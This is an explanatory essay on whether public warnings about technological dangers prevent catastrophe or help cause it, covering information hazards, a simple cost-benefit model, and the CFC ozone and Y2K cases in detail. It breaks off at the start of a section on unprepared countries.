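# Do public warnings about technological catastrophe prevent it or help bring it about?

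## How a warning can prevent a catastrophe or help cause it

A public warning about a technology is a statement to a general audience, meant to prompt action, that the technology may cause great harm. Chemists have issued such warnings about the gases in spray cans, physicists about nuclear war, programmers about faulty software and AI researchers about AI. Others with similar worries have raised them privately with a head of government or in a classified report.

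Public warnings get much of the credit for saving the ozone layer and some of the blame for al-Qaeda's interest in germ weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes a 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote that it became aware of such weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them". Both accounts could be true, because a public warning reaches the people who can remove a danger as well as the people who might want to use it. The result depends on what each of them does next.

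### Predictions that change what they predict

Predictions about human affairs, unlike predictions of the return of Halley's comet, can affect what they predict, because the people concerned hear them and adjust. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gave sociology the term for a prediction that comes true because people acted on it. Merton's illustration is an imaginary bank that is solvent and could pay out a good deal of cash at short notice. A rumour spreads that it is failing, a couple of dozen depositors queue for their money, the queue alarms others, and the bank fails. Merton also required the belief to be false at the start, a condition that everyday usage has mostly dropped. His example closest to technological danger is an arms build-up. Two governments each believe that war is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing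 stockpiles help to bring on the war.

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that fails because people acted on it. Nearly everyone who warns of a catastrophe hopes the prediction will fail in this way, yet Merton discussed the idea only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy".

Merton's bank fails because of a false rumour, but true statements can also do harm. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He first sorts these hazards by the form in which the information spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a competent developer needs. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention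 hazard arises when people draw attention to a known idea and so show hostile actors that it is worth pursuing. The other forms are bad examples that people imitate, signals that reveal something about the speaker, and vivid wording that provokes reactions dry prose would not. Bostrom also sorts the hazards by the type of harm they do, which ranges from strengthening an enemy to spoiling the end of a film.

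Attention hazards matter most for public warnings. Bostrom reasons that someone who wants to do harm has countless ways to do it and must search for the ones worth the effort. Experts who debate in public which attack they fear most help with that search, even if every fact they mention was already in a library.

A warning can inspire an attacker only if it describes a deliberate hazard, one that someone may choose to bring about, such as a bioweapon attack. Ozone loss and software faults are unintended hazards, which nobody wants to bring about.

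### How warnings help

A warning helps most directly when people hear it and build a defence. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper about whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out conditions that seem to apply to warnings in general. The defenders must not already know about the problem, enough additional people must start working on it, and a good solution must exist and be cheap enough to spread. A company can repair its own website centrally, and most users will accept a software update, but replacing physical locks is expensive.

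Warnings also lead governments to make rules. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, gives a small example. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, react in the body to form substances known to cause cancer. Nitrites also prevent botulism, so a ban would have replaced one danger with another. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound to block the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the carcinogens. Critics later called the episode an unfounded scare.

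A warning can also prevent a catastrophe by persuading the people who could build a dangerous technology not to. In 2000, as Bostrom notes, the computer scientist Bill Joy urged researchers to give up selected work in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology. Refusal protects people only as long as everyone able to build the technology joins in, whereas a vaccine protects those who take it whatever anyone else does.

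### How warnings backfire

The al-Qaeda case has an older parallel in Japan. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that when the Geneva Protocol publicly renounced biological weapons, Japan inferred that the Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own. This is a claim about Japan's motives, and a militarising state had other reasons to want new weapons. The case is therefore better evidence that public attention can encourage a weapons programme than of how much it encouraged this one.

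The effect of a warning depends largely on who the likely attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that defenders can openly discuss easily discovered dangers when the attackers are few and highly skilled, because such attackers probably know about them already or soon will. But if there are many unskilled attackers, most of them might never have thought of even an obvious-looking idea on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the danger is greatest from attackers between these extremes, who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it.

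Some warnings also contain details that attackers can use. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further, and raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. Software researchers partly address this problem through coordinated disclosure. They first tell the people who can fix a flaw, and tell the public only after a fix exists or a deadline passes.

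Simply suppressing information can backfire by drawing attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An adversary who notices that something is being concealed may conclude that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues add that a loud public dispute over whether scientists should have released something also draws attention to it.

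A warning can also start or speed up a capability race, in which each side builds a dangerous technology faster because it fears the other will have it first. Anyone who warns that a technology could destroy a country also implies that it is powerful, and some listeners will notice mainly the power. Bostrom argues that hurrying may hurt even the leader. If secrets leak faster as the leader's lead grows, extra speed adds little to that lead and brings both countries sooner to weapons that make war more destructive. A race can also worsen an unintended hazard, because builders in a hurry have less time for testing.

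Finally, a warning can be a false alarm, meaning that the danger would not have materialised even if nobody had acted. People who have heard a few false alarms will discount the next warning, even one from a different and more careful speaker. Bostrom describes a related problem in which able researchers protect their reputations by avoiding subjects that attract cranks, which leaves those subjects to less able people.

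### The net effect

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) reconciles two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere. Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity," and soldiers say "loose lips sink ships." Swire, a law professor, judges a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publishing the code of widely used software may tell attackers little while letting many programmers improve it, whereas publishing a military plan helps the enemy and hardly anyone else. The model also covers information that helps neither side and information that helps both. Most public warnings about deliberate hazards probably belong in the last group.

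When both effects are sizeable, somebody has to estimate them. The simplest account is the risk removed by defenders who act because of the warning, minus the risk added by actors whom the warning stirs:

**net benefit = (b × d × c) − (a × s)**

Here b is the baseline risk of catastrophe, d is the chance that the warning prompts defenders to act, and c is the share of the risk they then remove. The variable a is the chance that the warning inspires a new attacker, and s is the chance that this attacker succeeds.

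In a hypothetical example, the baseline risk of catastrophe is 2%. A warning has a 50% chance of making defenders cut that risk by 40%, which removes 0.4 percentage points on average. It also has a 10% chance of prompting a new attacker who succeeds 3% of the time, which adds 0.3 points, so the warning is just worth giving. If the chance of prompting an attacker were 20%, the warning would add 0.6 points and do more harm than good. The break-even point is about 13%, and nobody can estimate how likely a warning is to prompt an unknown attacker to within a few percentage points.

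| Case (all numbers invented) | Risk removed | Risk added | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 2%, 10% chance of a new attacker | 0.4 points | 0.3 points | down 0.1 |
| Same, with a 20% chance of a new attacker | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | up 0.2 |
| Baseline 10%, 10% chance of a new attacker | 2.0 points | 0.3 points | down 1.7 |
| Baseline 0.5%, 10% chance of a new attacker | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | up 0.2 |
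| Baseline 2%, unintended hazard, no race | 0.4 points | near zero | down 0.4 |

Defenders remove a share of the existing risk, while a new attacker adds the same amount however large that risk is. The case for a public warning is therefore strongest when the danger is already large and weakest when hardly anyone has thought of it, which is also when a warner is most likely to feel that they alone can help. If the hazard is unintended and there is no race, a warning adds almost no risk of this kind, and the remaining concerns are the burden of the precautions and the harm from being wrong.

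An assessment of a warning should count only the harm and benefit that the warning itself causes. Shevlane and Dafoe would therefore count less harm if attackers would have found the idea unaided, and less benefit if defenders already knew it. They reject the common argument that the harm should be discounted because another researcher will publish soon anyway. If every researcher reasoned that way, all of them would publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

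The calculation leaves out the possibility that defences also work against the new attacker. If they cut his chances by the same 40%, the tipping point rises from about 13% to about 17%. The formula also treats every catastrophe as equally bad and covers only one warning. If a false alarm lowered the chance of action on the next warning from 50% to 30%, that warning would reduce the risk by 0.24 percentage points instead of 0.4.

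### Why the record is hard to read

In the first row of the table, the warning lowers the risk from 2% to 1.9%. There would almost certainly be no catastrophe in that case, with or without the warning. We would need hundreds of thousands of comparable cases to tell 1.9% from 2% by counting disasters, and history has only a handful, no two alike. Anyone judging a particular warning therefore has to infer what would have happened without it from whether people changed what they were doing, when they changed it, and what reasons they gave at the time.

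Hansen and Tickner note that utilities in the United States had been retreating from nuclear power for years before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. By late 1975 they had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants, mostly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. Critics of precaution have said that fear after the accident stopped the building of nuclear plants in the country. Fear played some part, but much of the decline blamed on it was already happening.

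Hindsight also makes people misjudge warnings in predictable ways. When a warning prevents a disaster, it looks needless afterwards because no disaster happened, and the person who gave it can look like a scaremonger. This is the preparedness paradox. The opposite mistake, which gets less attention, is to credit someone with foresight when their warning helped cause the disaster. Merton observed that when a false prophecy fulfils itself, the prophet will cite events as proof that he was right all along.

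The famous cases are also not a random sample. People are more likely to write about an ignored warning that came true than about one that was ignored and wrong. Harm from warnings that drew attackers' attention to a technology is probably under-recorded too, because attackers rarely explain, as Zawahiri did in his message, where they got their ideas.

### A count of alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner made the most systematic attempt to find out how often precaution turns out to be needless. The 2001 volume of *Late Lessons* contained only cases where authorities ignored a warning and harm followed. Its editors had asked industry representatives for cases where precaution proved needless, but received none they could use. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities,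 industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation.

A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later science had shown with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not there. Four cases qualified: the US swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight. Of the rest, 28 were real risks, including ozone loss, and in 32 the science was unsettled. Another 11 had never led to regulation. In seven, the critics had looked at only part of the risk, and in six, the dispute was about a remedy that created dangers of its own.

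In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu, similar to the virus behind the pandemic of 1918–19, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the campaign over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was clearly wrong given what scientists knew that spring, and that seems fair, since acting on a warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. They are more critical of the process, because officials barely listened to dissenters and never properly discussed making the vaccine and holding it in reserve.

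Four out of 88 is not enough to support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The 88 are only the warnings that critics called false, and nobody knows how many warnings there were in total or how many false ones critics never wrote about. The first test also excludes every alarm that regulators declined to act on, including the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led British parents to refuse the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators are slow and wary of acting on thin evidence. If so, the small number may partly reflect officials' caution in screening out bad warnings, rather than the accuracy of the people who issue them.

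The sorting is open to dispute as well. In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objected that the 2007 version of the study labelled uncertain risks "real" on weak grounds, such as treating a statistical association as a proven cause, or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a true value. He argued that a reviewer using criteria like these could miss false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they stand by the main finding. Even if they are right, their count doesn't show how often a warning has given an attacker an idea, because nearly all of their cases are unintended hazards such as pollutants, food additives and medicines.

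## The warning about CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases containing carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Companies first sold them as refrigerants, because older refrigerants were flammable or toxic, and later used them to propel deodorant and hairspray out of cans. By 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, companies were selling 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs would thin the ozone layer, the region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments have since ended nearly all use of CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. This is the standard example of a warning that worked, and it mostly deserves that reputation, although the warning alone was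 responsible for only part of the progress.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs hardly react with anything, which is why they were safe in a kitchen. Rain doesn't wash them out of the air, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere doesn't break them up. They therefore stay in the air for decades while winds slowly mix them upward into the stratosphere. At heights of roughly 20 to 40 kilometres they meet a harsher kind of ultraviolet light, which knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule. Two reactions follow:

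Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which produces O₂ and frees the chlorine to destroy more ozone. Occasionally a chlorine atom takes hydrogen from methane instead and becomes hydrogen chloride. This stops the cycle temporarily, but another reaction can free the chlorine again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it drifts back down and rain removes it.

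Molina and Rowland based their warning on laboratory reaction rates, other scientists' measurements of CFCs in the air, and production figures. They had not measured any loss of ozone. Production of the two main CFCs was about 800,000 tonnes in 1972. They estimated that the molecules would last 40 to 150 years and that, even if production stopped growing, the amount in the air would rise to 10 to 30 times its level at the time. Chlorine would then enter the stratosphere about as fast as the nitrogen compounds that naturally limit the amount of ozone, and chlorine destroys ozone more efficiently than they do.

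An early warning was valuable because the damage would be slow to stop and slow to heal. CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere, so ozone loss would keep growing for some time after anyone first detected it, and recovery would then take decades. Molina and Rowland also noted that they had considered only reactions between gases, because chemists knew almost nothing about what chlorine might do on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere.

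### The spray can

In their *Nature* paper, Molina and Rowland were restrained and asked mainly for better estimates. The public warning came in September 1974, when they called for a ban at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and reporters picked up the story. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reconstructs what followed in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties. He draws mainly on Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* and a memoir by the American negotiator Richard Benedick.

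American demand for aerosol spray cans fell by more than half in a short time, before any federal rule required it. The recession of 1974–75 may explain a little of the drop, but recessions don't normally halve deodorant sales. Sunstein gives two reasons for the strong reaction. Researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier, estimating that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 7,000 more cases a year, and skin cancer is easy to picture. Spray cans were also easy to give up, since people could buy a roll-on or a pump bottle instead.

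The chemical industry disputed the warning with its own research and a publicity campaign. A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". He had a point, because nobody had yet observed the damage. Industry representatives also said that each year of delay would do no harm. That claim was weaker, because if the chemistry was right, the CFCs produced each year would stay in the air for decades.

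In 1977, before there was proof of harm, Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and so endanger health. The next year the agency banned CFCs as propellants except for essential uses, and American production of CFCs for aerosols fell by nearly 95%. Consumers had caused a good part of that decline before the ban by buying fewer aerosols. This also made the ban easier to pass, since manufacturers had little reason to fight long for a product that half its buyers had abandoned.

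### The stall

The ban applied mainly to American spray cans. Manufacturers abroad kept filling cans with CFCs, and demand kept growing for refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. Companies that reported to the industry's survey made about 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1974 and about 600,000 tonnes in 1982, but they were back to roughly 800,000 tonnes by 1987. Growth of 3% a year offsets a one-off cut of a quarter in ten years.

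European governments had the same scientific papers and did far less. The public was fairly indifferent, and officials listened to producers who spoke of high costs and tens of thousands of lost jobs. Most countries settled for voluntary codes. The British government paid particular attention to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers, whose exports earned the country foreign currency. According to Sunstein, Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions as a result.

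American interest faded as well. Ronald Reagan's administration was sceptical of new regulation, and the science appeared to be moving in the industry's favour. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of about 16%. It lowered the forecast to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984. In 1982 members of the US delegation to the international talks said that they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned. By 1984 it was reasonable to think that the CFC warning had been a false alarm.

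In 1983 the United States began to push for a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols, which would have cost it almost nothing because it already had a domestic ban. In 1985 American officials pointed to a new theory that ozone might collapse suddenly rather than decline gradually, and European leaders accused them of "scare-mongering". That March, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which recognised ozone depletion as a global problem (World Meteorological Organization [WMO], 2025) but set no limits on CFCs.

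### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Two months later, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Nobody had predicted this. The cause was within the gap that Molina and Rowland had noted eleven years before. Each winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps very cold air over Antarctica, and clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone once the sun returns. The 1974 warning had correctly blamed CFCs but missed the process that did the most dramatic damage.

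By 1987 the ozone hole had grown to the size of the United States, and the image of a hole in the earth's shield changed the politics immediately, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. An international review led by NASA concluded in 1986 that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses, but the panel that firmly blamed CFCs for the hole did not report until 1988, after governments had signed the treaty.

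DuPont changed sides in 1986 and supported an international freeze on emissions. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear but suggests several. The company had made progress with substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and they were bad for its image. DuPont also stood to sell the substitutes, as long as foreign firms could not keep selling cheaper CFCs. European officials suspected that American producers had developed substitutes in secret.

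Reagan's officials were still divided. The EPA wanted deep cuts and the budget office did not. According to Benedick, a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped break the deadlock by showing that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. In the EPA's estimates, which Sunstein reproduces, the benefits also exceeded the costs.

| EPA estimates (1985 dollars) | No controls | US applies the treaty alone | All parties apply it |
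|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefits to the US | none | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the US | none | $21 billion | $21 billion |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so, which is rare for a global environmental problem. But the figure for 2100 shows that American action alone would have delayed the ozone loss without preventing it, because other countries' emissions were expected to keep growing. The boycott and the aerosol ban had the same limitation.

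The dollar figures deserve some suspicion because they imply benefits about 170 times as large as the costs and rest on a projection of more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Sunstein's rough tally for the whole world up to 2060, based on a 1997 Canadian study, gives 333,500 deaths avoided and benefits about five times the costs. The treaty's benefits far exceed its costs on both estimates, and much of the difference between them probably comes from the longer period in the EPA's projection.

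In September 1987 negotiators from more than sixty countries met in Montreal. The Americans had proposed cuts of 95% and the Europeans a freeze. They settled on halving CFCs by 1998. Developing countries, which had caused very little of the problem, were allowed to increase their use for ten years before making cuts, and later received money from a common fund. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so that producers could not avoid the limits by moving there. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. By then the European Community was pressing for a clear timetable and ICI was interested in selling substitutes.

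### The world avoided

The ozone case is unusual because atmospheric scientists have estimated what would have happened without regulation. In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues ran a computer model that links the chemistry, temperature and winds of the atmosphere. They assumed that production of ozone-destroying chemicals would grow by 3% a year without limit, and compared the resulting ozone levels with those of 1980.

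In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The ozone holes over the poles last all year instead of only in spring. In the 2050s the stratosphere over the tropics becomes cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole, and ozone in the lower stratosphere there falls almost to zero within about five years. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn have more than doubled at the latitudes of Europe and the United States. The simulated ozone loss is much larger than the 15.7% the EPA forecast for 2050, so the officials who signed the treaty probably underestimated the damage they were preventing.

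*The Montreal Protocol Protects the Terrestrial Carbon Sink* (2021), a later study by Paul Young and colleagues, added plants to the calculation. Strong ultraviolet light stunts plants, and stunted plants absorb less carbon dioxide. Young and colleagues combined models of ozone, climate, plant damage and the carbon cycle, and tried a range of values for how much ultraviolet light harms growth. Without the treaty, plants and soils would hold between 325 and 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the last two decades of this century. The extra carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 0.5 to 1.0°C, on top of the warming from CFCs themselves, which are strong greenhouse gases.

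Both simulations assume that companies keep making more CFCs every year even as the consequences become obvious, so neither is a forecast of what people would really have done. Somebody would surely have acted long before the 2050s. The models also compare a world with regulation to one without it, so their results are an upper limit on what the warning achieved.

### The ozone layer in 2026

The parties to the treaty have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The gases already in the air are disappearing much more slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has dropped by about a third since peaking around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The UN-backed assessment of 2022 projected that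 ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, with a peak deficit of 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, attributed to an unusually powerful polar vortex. The hole averaged about 9.6 million square miles at its peak, and Newman estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000.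 The Ozone Secretariat added that ozone inside the hole stayed above the lows of the early 2000s.

The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that these emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay it by up to a decade, into the 2070s, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

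### How much credit the warning deserves

Sunstein gives most of the credit for the treaty to American self-interest, which officials measured in costs and benefits. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2012) disputed that lesson in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, and the environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw, commenting on a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable at all. The order of events supports some of this doubt. Before the economists' study settled the argument inside the administration, the United States had banned aerosols and called for international controls, DuPont had changed sides, and the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action. The study seems to have won over the last sceptics in a government that already largely favoured controls.

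Some of the other causes also trace back, at least in part, to the 1974 warning. American companies looked for substitutes because they had lost customers and then faced regulation. DuPont could support a treaty partly because it expected to have those substitutes. The economists could estimate the cost of ozone loss because scientists had spent a decade studying it in response to Molina and Rowland.

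British scientists had been measuring ozone in Antarctica since 1957 and would have seen it disappear even without the warning about CFCs. But without the earlier work on chlorine, they could not have explained the frightening loss, and CFC producers would have had an even better excuse to wait. Other chemists would probably have done that work before long. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had presented work on chlorine and ozone at a conference in Kyoto in 1973, a year before the *Nature* paper.

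The contrast between America and Europe is the best evidence that publicity mattered as well as the science. Chemists on both continents could read the same papers. In America the public took fright, sales collapsed, a ban followed and companies began to look for alternatives. European governments, facing little public concern, resisted controls until after the ozone hole appeared. Britain's export interests explain some of the difference, so the comparison is far from clean, but it is better evidence than most historical cases offer.

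If output of the two main CFCs had grown by 3% a year after 1974, instead of falling and then recovering, companies would, on a rough estimate, have made nearly 4 million tonnes more by 1987, or about five years' worth at the 1974 rate. The warning caused only part of that reduction, because the recession would have lowered output anyway. Its larger effect was probably that an explanation, a partial ban and a search for substitutes were already in place when scientists discovered the hole, and governments agreed on a treaty less than two and a half years later. A hole the size of the United States would very likely have led to a treaty eventually, but the warning probably brought it forward by several years, perhaps a decade. That matters a great deal because each year's emissions last for most of a century.

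Few warnings will have conditions as favourable as the one about CFCs. Ozone loss was an unintended hazard, so Molina and Rowland could safely explain the whole mechanism in print. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, which gave governments someone to bargain with, and the largest of them could hope to profit from the replacements. Spray cans were easy to give up. Scientists could measure both the gases and the ozone, so it was possible to settle the dispute about the danger.

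The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases, shows how much the cost of acting matters. Scientists had publicly warned about those gases too, but prominent studies suggested that the treaty would cost the United States far more than the country would gain, and developing countries such as China had no obligation to cut emissions. The Senate opposed it 95 to 0. Magraw thinks that Sunstein plays down the differences between the two problems, and they are large, since fossil fuels power most of the economy, while CFCs were used in products such as refrigerators and hairspray. That difference in scale is a good reason not to expect the next warning to go as well as the one about CFCs.

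## The warning about the Y2K computer bug

The Y2K bug, or millennium bug, was a fault in computer programs that stored the year as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. During the 1990s, consultants, officials and journalists warned that it might cut off electricity, ground aircraft and wipe out bank records when 1999 ended. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the date passed with only minor trouble. Like ozone loss, the bug was an unintended hazard, but here people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the bug would have done little damage anyway.

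### How the fault worked

In the 1960s programmers kept data on punched cards with room for 80 characters, and computer storage was very expensive, so it made sense to leave out the "19". Few of them expected anyone to be running the same programs in 2000. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes what went wrong at the German Opera in Berlin, whose payroll software handled a state subsidy for employees with children. For a child born in 1995, the program should have calculated:

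2000 − 1995 = 5

With two-digit years, the sum became:

00 − 95 = −95

The program apparently ignored the minus sign, treated the child as 95 years old and denied the parents their subsidy. The same fault could cause errors in any program that sorted dates, compared them or counted the days between them. Programs that handled future dates failed before 2000. In the late 1980s, according to a story Thomas repeats, the stock system at Marks and Spencer rejected tinned meat that would expire in 2000 because it read the year as 1900.

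The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits. This removed the ambiguity for good, but programmers had to change the stored data as well as the programs, and coordinate the change across every system that exchanged dates. A cheaper repair, called windowing, left the data alone and added a rule for working out the century, typically by treating 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The opera's calculation then comes out right, because 00 becomes 2000 and 95 becomes 1995. But a windowed program fails again when dates pass the end of its window. Many companies replaced their old systems instead, and some organisations set their clocks back.

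### From an office joke to national programmes

Programmers knew about the fault long before the public did. Time reports that in 1977 Peter de Jager, a young Canadian computer operator at IBM, pointed it out to his manager, who laughed. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, describes a similar case at a British bank where he worked before becoming a computer security researcher at Cambridge. In 1986 his boss warned the bank privately that its new accounting software would start to fail in 1999. The board had already approved the software, so senior managers refused to hear objections, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs.

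In September 1993, de Jager published an article comparing the approach of 2000 to the moments before a car crash. He predicted billions of dollars' worth of programming work and complained that his profession was reluctant to face the problem. He used starker language in *You've got to be Kidding!* (1997), asking readers to imagine every unrepaired program in the world stopping on 1 January 2000, with no air traffic, no traffic lights and no deliveries to shops.

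Publicity mattered because the people who understood the fault could not authorise the repairs. Thomas cites a British survey of 535 organisations from May 1995, in which 70% of IT managers but only 15% of senior managers were fully aware of the problem. Just 8% of the organisations had done a full audit. By 1997 most accountancy firms had told their clients to get their critical systems certified, warning that auditors might otherwise be unable to approve their accounts.

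Governments mostly followed. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council to prepare federal agencies and, as the White House (1998) put it, to increase awareness in the private sector. The British government set aside £70 million that year to help small and medium-sized businesses. In December about 120 countries sent delegates to a meeting at the United Nations, though John Koskinen, who chaired the American council, thought probably half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates to the next meeting, in June 1999.

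Companies also needed to know whether their suppliers' equipment would work, but suppliers feared the legal consequences of answering. Anderson describes reassuring letters that lawyers seemed to have written to promise nothing. In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about Y2K. The act also eased their fear that sharing information with competitors would break antitrust law.

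### What the repairs cost

Nobody knows how much the world spent preparing for the Y2K bug. An article in The Conversation gives the commonly cited figure of about $300 billion but no source. The figure may come from an estimate of $320 billion by the research firm International Data Corporation (IDC), which appears in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The committee put American spending at about $100 billion, while IDC put it at $134 billion and Gartner at $150–225 billion. A Newsweek journalist estimated worldwide spending at $500 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the UN and the World Bank had set up to coordinate national efforts, estimated that private organisations had spent $200 billion.

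Thomas gives a range of $300–500 billion and calls it "not well evidenced". All these totals probably overstate the extra cost of the bug, because they include computers and software that some companies would have bought a few years later anyway.

### What happened in 2000

Computers failed in many countries in 2000. The examples below come from Thomas and from the International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000).

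| What failed | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Laboratory software used by nine British hospitals, which miscalculated women's ages | More than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome |
| A Pentagon system for processing satellite intelligence, after a faulty Y2K repair | No data for two and a half hours, then only a trickle from five satellites for several days |
| The automatic disinfecting feature on some kidney dialysis machines | A worldwide alert about the risk of infection, but no reported injuries |
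| All 18 of the Hong Kong police's breath-testing instruments | No results from them until engineers fixed them, within ten days |
| Card-payment software that some American shops had not updated | Some customers faced repeated charges for one purchase |
| Heating in a South Korean apartment complex | About 900 families lost their heat |

Lists like these can overstate some failures and miss others. The Senate committee could not verify every incident on its own list. Thomas includes 15 shutdowns of nuclear reactors in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but the official lists include only minor faults at plants in three of those countries and a drop in output at one in Ukraine. But companies had no reason to publicise faults they could quietly repair, so the true number of failures was probably much higher than anyone recorded.

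### The countries and firms that did little

Some countries and many small firms prepared much less than others. If the repairs had prevented a disaster, the less prepared countries and firms should have suffered one.

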